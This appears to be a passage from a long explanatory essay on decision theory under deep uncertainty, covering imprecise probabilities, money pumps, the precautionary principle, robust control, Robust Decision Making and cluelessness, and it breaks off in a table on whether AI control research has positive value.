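Another response is to require people to plan ahead, so that anyone who turns down Bet A must accept Bet B. Elga compares two situations in which Sally is considering Bet B. In one, she has already turned down Bet A, and in the other, she was never offered it. Her beliefs about the claim and her possible winnings from Bet B are the same in both. Since Sally cares only about money, Elga sees no reason for her past choice to matter.

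Levi had already considered cases like Elga's and accepted that a rational person might decline both bets. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Sahlin and the philosopher Paul Weirich found a more direct problem, which Elga accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows maxmin and looks ahead will see that accepting Bet A leads to accepting Bet B and a sure gain of $5, while declining Bet A leads to declining Bet B and gaining nothing, so that person accepts both.

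However, Elga adds that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. An example by the philosopher Roger White shows how. White paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes a claim you know nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and the claim lands face up. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Before you looked, your probability for heads was 0.5. Now it equals your probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation.

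Suppose you are offered a bet that wins you $15 if the coin landed heads and loses you $10 if it landed tails. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50, so you would accept it. After you look, its lowest expected value is −$10, so under maxmin you would decline it. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

White concludes that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities, since you know in advance that your opinion will widen and have no reason to widen it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reply that what you see is relevant. A committee member who thinks the claim is probably true should take seeing it as evidence of heads, and one who thinks it is probably false should take seeing it as evidence of tails. Both reason correctly, but their opinions end up further apart. This makes dilation less mysterious, but it doesn't make it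 sensible to pay to stay ignorant.

Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn. If a regulator's set includes every probability from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule can move the values inside the range, but the range stays 0 to 1 however much evidence arrives. Walley thought this was what one should expect from complete ignorance, and that nearly complete ignorance was a better starting point. If the range instead runs from 0.01 to 0.99, evidence that is ten times as likely if the rule works moves it to between about 0.09 and 0.999. The lower end is still far below the break-even, but enough further evidence like this would raise it above that point.

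### When options stay unranked

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. If the regulator thought that adopting the safety rule and making no change were equally good, reducing the harm from making no change by one unit would make it the better option. Under maximality, the two remain unranked, because making no change is now worth +1 and the rule's expected value ranges from −10 to +15. Critics argue that people with such gaps in their preferences can end up worse off for no reason.

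One way to show this is with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off even though their preferences allowed each one. Suppose the regulator adopts the safety rule, which is permissible. Later it repeals the rule at an administrative cost of one unit, which is also permissible, because −1 and the range from −10 to +15 are unranked. The regulator again has no safety rule, but it is one unit worse off than when it started.

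Nothing required the regulator to make either change, so this shows only that it might lose out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a longer series in which the person has to lose. In the regulator's case, it starts with no safety rule and receives four offers, and the series ends as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one unit and continue without the rule.
2. Pay two units and continue without the rule.
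3. Adopt the rule at no extra cost.
4. Adopt the rule and pay one unit.

A regulator could keep its original position for free by turning down all four offers, but reasoning backward from the last offer shows why it won't. At offer 4, either choice is permissible. Turning down offer 3 could therefore lead to paying for a rule that was available free, and could not lead to anything better than the free rule, so the regulator should accept offer 3. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between paying two units and getting the rule free. These options are unranked, so it might pay. Turning down offer 1 could therefore cost two units instead of one, and could not lead to anything that ranks above paying one unit. The regulator should therefore accept offer 1, and so it pays for what it already had.

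This argument assumes that only the options still available matter. A regulator could instead refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then decline to pay for the rule at offer 4, because it had just turned the rule down for free, and decline to pay two units at offer 2, because it had refused to pay one. It would have no reason to accept offer 1. Gustafsson objects that options a person has already given up are sunk costs, which is close to Elga's point about Sally. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments in general depend on substantive assumptions, including one that is probably false. Remembering past offers is not difficult for a regulator, and it seems worth doing to avoid a pointless loss.

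A different puzzle comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a version about careers. You can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet, and a dollar more in salary for either would not settle it. You must choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
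| Sweetened gamble | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives you the same chance of each career plus a dollar, so it seems clearly better. But you know that however the coin lands, you won't prefer what the sweetened gamble gives you. If it lands heads, for example, you will be comparing life as a poet plus a dollar with life as a lawyer, and you can't rank them. Some philosophers conclude that you may defer to your better-informed self and have no preference between the gambles now.

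Francis and Gustafsson answer that deferring in this way can't be right in general. Suppose you could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the terms are bad enough, you should still not bet. They also point out that both gambles give you the same chance of a poet's more fulfilling life and the same chance of a lawyer's higher pay, so the only difference left is the dollar. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), also favours comparing the chances. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, argues that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy every plausible constraint.

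In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related puzzle to argue that all outcomes can be ranked. Two people will each become an artist or a banker, and neither life ranks above the other. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become artists if the coin lands heads, with slightly higher pay than the artist gets in the first lottery, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, so the higher pay for artists makes the second lottery better for both. Yet neither outcome of the second lottery ranks above either outcome of the first.

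This conflicts with a principle they call Negative Dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Anyone who thinks the two lives are unrankable must therefore give up either Negative Dominance or the principle that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance using an example in which you choose between two job offers. The first gives you a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The second gives you an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. You could reasonably prefer the first offer even if you couldn't rank it against either possible result of the second.

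Maximality leads to the same conflict. Suppose two similar regions could each adopt the safety rule, and write v for its expected value in each, which lies between −10 and +15. Under one plan, a coin decides which region gets it, so the total is v either way. Under another, both regions get it if the coin lands heads, with a saving of one unit from sharing inspectors, and neither gets it if the coin lands tails. The second plan is worth:

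0.5 × (2v + 1) + 0.5 × 0 = v + 0.5

This is better than v under every distribution, so maximality favours the second plan. But 2v + 1 and v are unranked, and so are 0 and v. For any particular value of v, at least one outcome of the second plan beats v, but the regulator doesn't know which: the heads outcome does if v is above −1, and the tails outcome does if v is below 0. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker version of Negative Dominance that would allow this, and it seems to keep most of the original's appeal.

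Their main argument concerns lotteries with known probabilities, so it applies most directly to disagreements about values, such as how to weigh a worker's injury against a bystander's. It does not show that the evidence always fixes a probability. A more pressing worry is that maximality leaves options unranked so often, and some philosophers use it to argue that we are clueless about the total effects of nearly everything we do.

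### The precautionary principle

Public bodies rarely mention maxmin, but many endorse the precautionary principle. A well-known version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This claim is modest, since someone who maximises expected value also thinks that precautions can be worthwhile before the evidence is conclusive. Under stronger versions, regulators should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm unless its supporters can show that it is safe. These versions resemble maxmin because the worst plausible case determines the decision.

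The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, including doing nothing. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread. Delaying a new drug may prevent side effects while patients die of the disease it treats. In the safety rule example, a regulator could argue that precaution requires the rule because operators have not shown that the activity is safe, while an opponent could argue that precaution forbids the rule because supporters have not shown that it won't raise harm from 100 to 160. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

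Defenders answer that a regulator should apply the principle to all the options at once and only in suitable cases. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapts John Rawls's conditions for using a maxmin rule. The rule applies when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and face alternatives that include outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic possibilities. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it.

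These restrictions answer the charge that the principle always rules out every option, but they also prevent it from giving guidance in many ordinary cases. The safety rule fails Gardiner's test because the 40 units of harm it might avert matter as much, unit for unit, as the 60 it might add. A regulator would have a much stronger case for precaution if it could cheaply prevent a possible catastrophe without creating a comparable danger. If both acting and waiting could lead to catastrophe, the principle would not determine which to choose.

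Where analysts can estimate probabilities, even roughly, they may not need a special principle to justify strong precautions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews economic models of climate policy that assign probabilities to tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In one model, including five interacting tipping points raised the initial estimate of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. The estimate depends on the probabilities the modellers chose and on whether the model describes the climate and the economy correctly.

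## How should doubt about the model itself enter the decision?

A regulator can use a set of probabilities to express doubt about the numbers in a model, but the model's structure can also be wrong. The safety rule might affect harm in a way that the regulator's two-row table leaves out, and no range for the chance of success would account for that effect. The regulator can average over several models, adjust how strongly it acts, or look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right.

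### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more uncertain fact. The decision-maker gives each model a weight equal to the probability that it is right, and uses the weights to average the models' results. Suppose the regulator is 80% confident in the model that gives the safety rule a value of +5, and thinks that if this model fails the rule is worth −30 on average. The overall value is:

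0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−30) = 4 − 6 = −2

The regulator should now reject the rule. The break-even weight is 30/35, or about 0.86, so a chance of failure above one in seven reverses the decision.

Evidence changes the weights by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the regulator learns that few operators left when a neighbouring region adopted a similar rule, and that this outcome was three times as likely if the regulator's model is right as if it is wrong. The odds in favour of the model then rise from 4:1 to 12:1, which increases its weight to 0.92 and makes the rule worth about +2.3.

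The regulator can use evidence to weight an alternative only if the alternative makes predictions. News about departures, for example, counts for or against "operators will leave". "My model is wrong somehow" makes no particular predictions, so the regulator has to choose its weight by judgement. If the regulator leaves it out, the listed models share all the weight. As data accumulate, nearly all of that weight will usually go to whichever model fits least badly, even if every model on the list is wrong.

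### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at almost zero. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe, X, on the assumption that its argument, A, is sound. The probability that matters is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

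Flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. One analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

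An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

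Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra doubt could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. In their case doubt tends to raise the estimate, because they start from a probability so close to zero that almost any other value is higher. The safety rule's 0.65 is far from both 0 and 1, so doubt about the argument behind it doesn't by itself make the rule look better or worse. The effect depends on what the regulator expects to happen if the model fails.

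### Where could the −30 come from?

The table keeps the 0.2 chance of failure and changes only the rule's value in that case.

| If the model is wrong, the regulator expects that | Value in that case | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has no effect | 0 | +4 |
| The rule does as well as similar rules have done | −1 | +3.8 |
| The rule is equally likely to work or backfire | −10 | +2 |
| The rule has a 30% chance of working | −30 | −2 |
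| The rule is sure to backfire | −60 | −8 |

The overall value reaches zero when the failure case is worth −20. To reject the rule because the model may be wrong, the regulator needs a reason to think that the rule would usually do harm if the model failed.

There is some reason to expect a value below zero. Designers choose a rule because their model predicts it will work, so if the model is wrong, the benefit may disappear while the costs and side effects remain. But this supports a small negative number better than −30. In Welsh and Rocque's review of crime prevention, null results outnumbered harmful ones by about 18 to 1, so most failed programmes seem to have done little. The arrhythmia drugs show that a wrong model can also lead to serious harm, which makes the average hard to estimate from typical cases.

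The best support for −30 would be a specific rival model, such as one in which most operators can move abroad cheaply. Others could examine it and test its predictions. Without one, an opponent of the rule can assume a 20% chance of −30 and get an overall value of −2, while a supporter can assume a 20% chance of +30 and get +10. The regulator also has to check that the rival model covers a possibility not already counted. The original calculation already includes a 0.35 chance that activity moves to less careful operators, so adding a penalty for that would count it twice.

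Ord and colleagues face this difficulty when they discuss the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The experiment is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They admit that nobody has much idea what this chance is, and conclude that the experiment's defenders had more work to do.

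That seems too demanding if the only reason for concern is that a safety proof might contain a mistake, because a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for an earlier accelerator that had been running for five years. The safety case relied on the Earth having survived so far, but anyone alive to observe the Earth would find that it had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

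Independent arguments can reduce the danger from any single flaw. The Large Hadron Collider's safety report argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. A mistake in the physics shared by all three would make that chance much higher.

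### Doing less when the effect is uncertain

A regulator may not have to choose between adopting a policy and rejecting it, because many policies come in different strengths. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out how strong a policy should be when nobody knows exactly how well it works. Let T be the change that the policymaker wants and d the dose of the policy. Each unit of the dose has an uncertain effect, with mean m and standard deviation s. If the policymaker wants to minimise the average squared distance from the target, the quantity to minimise is:

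(md − T)² + s²d²

The first term is the squared distance between the average result and the target. The second is the variance of the result, which grows with the dose. Setting the derivative to zero gives m(md − T) + s²d = 0, and so:

d = T × m / (m² + s²)

With m = 1 and s = 2, the best dose is a fifth of the target. If the target is 10, the figures are:

| Dose | Average effect | Squared distance of the average from the target | Variance | Total |
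|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

A dose of 10 would hit the target on average, but it is four times as bad as doing nothing. If the effect is normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that any dose would make things worse, yet the best dose is still above zero. In this model, whether to act depends on the sign of the average effect, while uncertainty about the effect changes how strongly to act.

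Brainard also found that a policymaker with several instruments should generally use all of them. If a second instrument has the same mean and standard deviation as the first, and its effect is independent, the best plan uses about 1.7 units of each. The expected squared error falls from 80 to 67 because errors in the two effects partly cancel.

The advice to do less depends on measuring loss as the squared distance from a target. The safety rule has an average effect of 5 and a standard deviation of about 48. Suppose the regulator could adopt the rule at any strength, with proportional effects. If the target were exactly 40 units of harm averted, Brainard's formula would recommend about 9% of full strength. But a risk-neutral regulator who counts every unit of harm equally should adopt the whole rule, since the expected value is 5 times its strength. Squared distance makes more sense for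 inflation, where overshooting the target is also bad, than for injuries, where preventing more than the target number is not a loss.

Central bankers have taken the principle seriously. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Alan Blinder advised them to work out the best policy as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". Blinder thought this advice extremely wise but acknowledged that the result is not robust.

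The result can reverse if the policy tends to work better when other things go badly, because it then acts as insurance. Suppose outside events also affect the outcome, and let c be their covariance with the policy's effect. The best dose becomes (mT − c)/(m² + s²). In this case c is negative, which raises the dose. In the example, a covariance of −45 raises it from 2 to 11, which is more than the policymaker would use under certainty. Uncertainty about outside events that is unrelated to the policy's effect leaves the dose unchanged.

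*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) uses a model of a central bank to show that people's expectations can also make caution counterproductive. Take m = 1 and s = 2 again, and suppose a slump calls for an interest rate one percentage point lower. If the slump surprises everybody, the bank cuts by 0.2 points and inflation ends up 0.8 points below target. If firms foresee the slump, they also foresee the bank's cautious response and expect low inflation, which holds prices down and forces the bank to cut further. The bank ends up cutting by the full point anyway, and inflation is 4 points below target. It would do better to commit in advance to responding fully to foreseen slumps. The Banque de France notes that the model is too stylised to show how much harm caution does in practice.

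### Planning against a slightly wrong model

Brainard's policymaker knows the average effect and the standard deviation. Robust control, which economists adapted from engineering, is for someone who has a model but fears that it is slightly wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who tries to make the chosen policy fail by altering the model. The opponent pays a penalty that grows as the altered model moves away from the original. The value of a policy is:

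V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λR(p‖q) }

Here q is the original model, p is the altered one, and E_p[u] is the policy's expected utility under p. R is relative entropy, which measures how easily one could tell the two models apart from data. A high λ penalizes alterations heavily, so it represents trust in the original model.

For the safety rule, the opponent can change only the chance of success. Rejecting the rule is always worth zero. The calculation gives these values for adopting it:

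| λ | Chance of success the opponent picks | Value of the rule, including the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.65 | +5 |
| 500 | 0.60 | +2.7 |
| 200 | 0.53 | −0.9 |
| 100 | 0.41 | −7.1 |

The regulator should reject the rule if λ is below about 236. A value of λ means little by itself, so Anderson, Hansen and Sargent's *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* ties it to past data: a decision-maker should worry about alterations to the model that past data could not have revealed. If the 0.65 comes from 20 similar rules, a true rate of 0.53 would mean two or three fewer successes, which could easily be chance. With 500 similar rules, it would mean about 60 fewer, which somebody would have noticed. A λ of 200 is reasonable in the first case but too cautious in the second.

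For a single model like this one, the formula gives the same choices as a particular kind of risk aversion. An outsider could not tell from the regulator's choices whether it distrusted its model or disliked large losses.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to a decision-maker who has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. The opponent may pick any distribution, but the penalty grows with its distance from the nearest listed model. If the penalty weight λ is infinite, the opponent can use only the listed models, and the decision criterion becomes maxmin. If λ is finite, the decision can go against every listed model. Suppose two models give the safety rule success probabilities of 0.62 and 0.75. Both favour adoption, and maxmin values the rule at +2, but with λ at 200 its value falls to about −4.

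Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* separates doubt about the models themselves from doubt about the weights assigned to them. A regulator who doubts only the weights needs evidence about which model is right, while one who doubts both models should look for assumptions they share.

Worst-case reasoning can favour stronger action. According to Dupraz and colleagues, studies that apply robust control to monetary policy usually recommend a stronger response, whereas Brainard recommended caution. In one of these studies, by Giannoni, the worst case is that inflation and output go badly wrong because the central bank responds too weakly. Barlevy has shown that this result depends on the situations economists chose to study, and that the same method can recommend caution in others. Doubt about a model therefore favours doing more if the problem is a greater danger than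 the policy meant to address it, and doing less otherwise.

### Testing a plan against many futures

The methods described so far reduce the models to a single value for each policy. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed, keeps the results separate so that people can see where a policy fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the steps:

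1. The people involved agree on goals, options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, compare the costs and benefits of the versions, and repeat the process if necessary.

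The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method to check a plan it had made in 2005. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and a sevenfold increase in recycled water, and it ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures running to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the futures.

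Six factors varied across the futures, but the high costs came from a combination of three. The plan generally worked unless rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all in the same future. When the analysts let the agency check its supplies every five years and adjust, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage early, which failed in 25 futures. More ambitious versions almost eliminated failures but would have been harder to carry out.

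In another case, the dispute was over whether renewing a policy would cost taxpayers money or save it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress considered renewing the scheme. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of model runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

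The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the scheme would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. At almost any other level of compensation, the scheme saved money, because insured owners would need less government aid. Congress renewed the scheme. A sensitivity analysis of the official estimate could also have revealed these savings, but only if someone had thought to vary the compensation Congress would pay.

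These accounts come from the method's developers, who had reason to choose successes. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method's effectiveness still needs more extensive evaluation.

### A hundred models of climate policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, took a similar approach to emissions. Economists disagree about how to model each part of the problem, so the researchers combined five models of population and growth, two of the climate, two of the cost of cutting emissions, and five of the damage from warming, which gave 100 model structures.

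They found the best emissions path for each structure and then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 structures. They averaged over any uncertain numbers with known distributions within a structure, but not over the structures themselves. They then chose the path with the smallest maximum regret across the structures.

The chosen path eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, while about 80% of the candidates take longer. Across the 100 structures, its peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. For all the candidates together, the average is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. The path that maximises average welfare when all the structures have equal weight reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the chosen path.

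Fast cuts do well because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret was about 15 times as great. The worst cases came mainly from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

The researchers attribute the faster cuts to a shift from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret, but one of their results complicates this. They found that the candidate path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero emissions by 2050. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best paths minus its own average welfare. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the path with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare.

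Ordinary averaging would therefore have chosen a fast path from the same 100 candidates. The slower path was not among them, because the researchers found it in a separate search over all possible paths. Its later date must come from that wider choice or a problem with the search, not from a different attitude to average regret. The minimax result still stands, but the 30-year gap is weak evidence that averaging leads to slower cuts.

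### Do the futures hide probabilities?

Robust Decision Making appeals to people who can't agree on probabilities, but choosing which futures to test can reintroduce judgments about probability. Suppose an analyst tests the safety rule with success probabilities spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.75. The rule has a positive expected value in 60% of the cases, but in only 43% if the range starts at 0.4. People who rely on the claim that the rule "passes in most futures" would in effect be accepting the analyst's view of which futures deserve attention.

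Minimax regret assigns no weights to futures, but its result still depends on which futures are included. Rennels and colleagues included five models of climate damage but only two of the cost of cutting emissions. Both cost models came from the same source and differed in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit. The set therefore did little to cover a world in which cutting emissions is far more expensive than expected, where fast cuts would cause the most regret. The researchers acknowledge that they had few usable cost models. Adding more could reduce the difference between the two mistakes.

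Defenders reply that the method uses the futures to find out which probabilities matter. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to prefer one option to another. Suppose the revised water plan costs an extra $10 million and would save $50 million if all three dry conditions occurred together. The revision is worth the money if the chance of that combination is above 20%, so planners only need to judge whether the chance is above or below this break-even value.

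*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) makes a similar point with a study of Boston's reservoirs. Analysts started from the goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would prevent it. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry or wet enough, which they could do more credibly than forecast the local climate in detail. But "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disaster. A planner deciding how much to spend on avoiding a shortfall has to divide the category again, and each division needs another probability.

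This is a good answer to the complaint that counting futures hides the weights given to them, provided analysts report the conditions for failure as well as the counts. It doesn't help with futures that nobody included, and leaving one out has the same effect on the results as giving it a probability of zero.

### Use in AI policy

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for applying Robust Decision Making to the safety policies of leading AI companies. These policies focus on preventing harm, for example by testing a model before release, and give much less guidance on how companies and governments should respond together if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what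 they would then do. The authority could compare the plans and look for gaps before a crisis.

The registry would supply the kind of information a stress test needs, but Mengesha is proposing an institution and does not report failure rates for particular AI policies. To calculate those rates, analysts would need a model that connects a policy to its results. The California water agency could use measurements of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but a model of AI policy would have to represent how companies, governments and users respond to rules and to one another. Mengesha also points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak, which makes failure harder to define.

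A rough model might still be useful. RAND could not predict what Congress would do after a terrorist attack, but it could show that the official estimate of the insurance scheme depended on assuming that Congress would do nothing. Analysts of an AI safety rule could similarly look for the assumptions about companies' responses that determine whether the rule reduces or increases harm, even if they could not tell which were right.

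## Do unforeseen consequences defeat the comparison?

The regulator's table has two rows, but the safety rule will also have effects that neither row describes. An operator who leaves the industry may start another business. A worker who avoids an injury may have a child who would otherwise never have existed, and that child's descendants will affect other people for as long as there are people. If all these effects count, the +5 covers only a tiny part of them. The regulator may then have no justified view about whether adopting or rejecting the rule has better total consequences, a position philosophers call "cluelessness".

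### From Lenman to Mogensen

James Lenman raised the problem as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. Her distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Even small actions can affect which people exist by changing when people meet and conceive children, and these effects spread through later generations. Lenman argues that foreseeable consequences are a negligible share of the total, so a theory that judges actions by their total consequences gives people almost no guidance.

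Someone who maximises expected value has a partial answer, because calculating an expectation does not require knowing what will happen. Hilary Greaves developed this answer in *Cluelessness* (2016) and showed its limits. Stopping traffic to help someone across a road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting the traffic pass, and we have no more evidence for one possibility than for the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The long-run effects make no difference in expectation, so the choice depends on the benefit to the pedestrian.

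Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think one of two actions has better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bednets that protect children from malaria save lives, but they may also change birth rates, population size and economic growth for generations. Researchers can argue about the direction of each effect, and the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical.

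Suppose an action has a visible benefit of 5 units, and its long-run effect is either a million units of good or a million units of harm. If the two long-run effects are exactly equally likely, the action's expected value is +5. But if the evidence is consistent with any probability of the good effect from 0.49 to 0.51, the expected value ranges from about −20,000 to +20,000, and the visible benefit hardly matters.

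Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) combines complex cluelessness with maximality, under which one option is better only if it does better under every distribution in the set. It compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The Against Malaria Foundation seems far better when only near-term effects are counted. Once long-run effects are included, each charity may do better under some reasonable distributions, and maximality then ranks neither above the other. Mogensen presents this as a difficulty for people who care about the distant future and have firm views about where to give, because they seem to lack a convincing decision theory that supports those views and takes their uncertainty seriously.

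### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates a more general argument from a series of essays published in 2025. It starts from unawareness, which covers both consequences that nobody has conceived of and consequences that people have conceived of only in outline. The argument has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, a person must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that action the higher expected value.
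2. **Conceptual.** Someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds to expect this of either action, or to expect the two to be equal.
3. **Empirical.** People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another based on an impartial comparison of total consequences, which counts everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live.

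The normative premise is meant to exclude defences such as "preventing obvious disasters is a good rule of thumb". A rule of thumb supports an action in the relevant sense only if following it tends to improve the total, and somebody has to explain why. The premise does not require certainty about the ideal verdict or an exact calculation.

The conceptual premise extends the case for sets of probabilities. A person betting on a coin of unknown bias can describe both outcomes exactly and is unsure only how likely they are. But a future in which "AI systems take over" could be any of many different worlds, some far better than others. DiGiovanni thinks that any single value for such a future would be arbitrary, so an action's expected value becomes a range. The choice of action then depends on maximality again.

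DiGiovanni bases the empirical premise partly on how little anyone knows about the mechanisms involved, such as how a civilisation with superhuman AI would develop, and partly on past cases in which new considerations reversed earlier conclusions. In one example, from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a medieval person who wanted to help the distant future would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. More recently, campaigners have tried to reduce factory farming by telling people how intelligent farm animals are, which may increase suffering if people respond by eating a larger number of smaller animals. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have helped to inspire the companies now building it.

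These examples show that reversals can happen, but several are uncertain, and people remember them because they were surprising. Nobody has counted the considerations that left a conclusion unchanged, so the examples cannot provide a base rate like the one for crime prevention programmes. DiGiovanni uses the same selection problem to support the argument. People tend to discover considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they know about may be a biased sample of all that matter, and they don't know the direction of the bias.

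### An AI safety programme with either sign

DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. This research might change the probabilities of several futures in which somebody's values become permanently fixed. The table below uses one set of probability changes and two sets of values for these futures, which differ only for a future under benevolent humans.

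| Future | Change in probability | First value | Contribution | Second value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in permanent control | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
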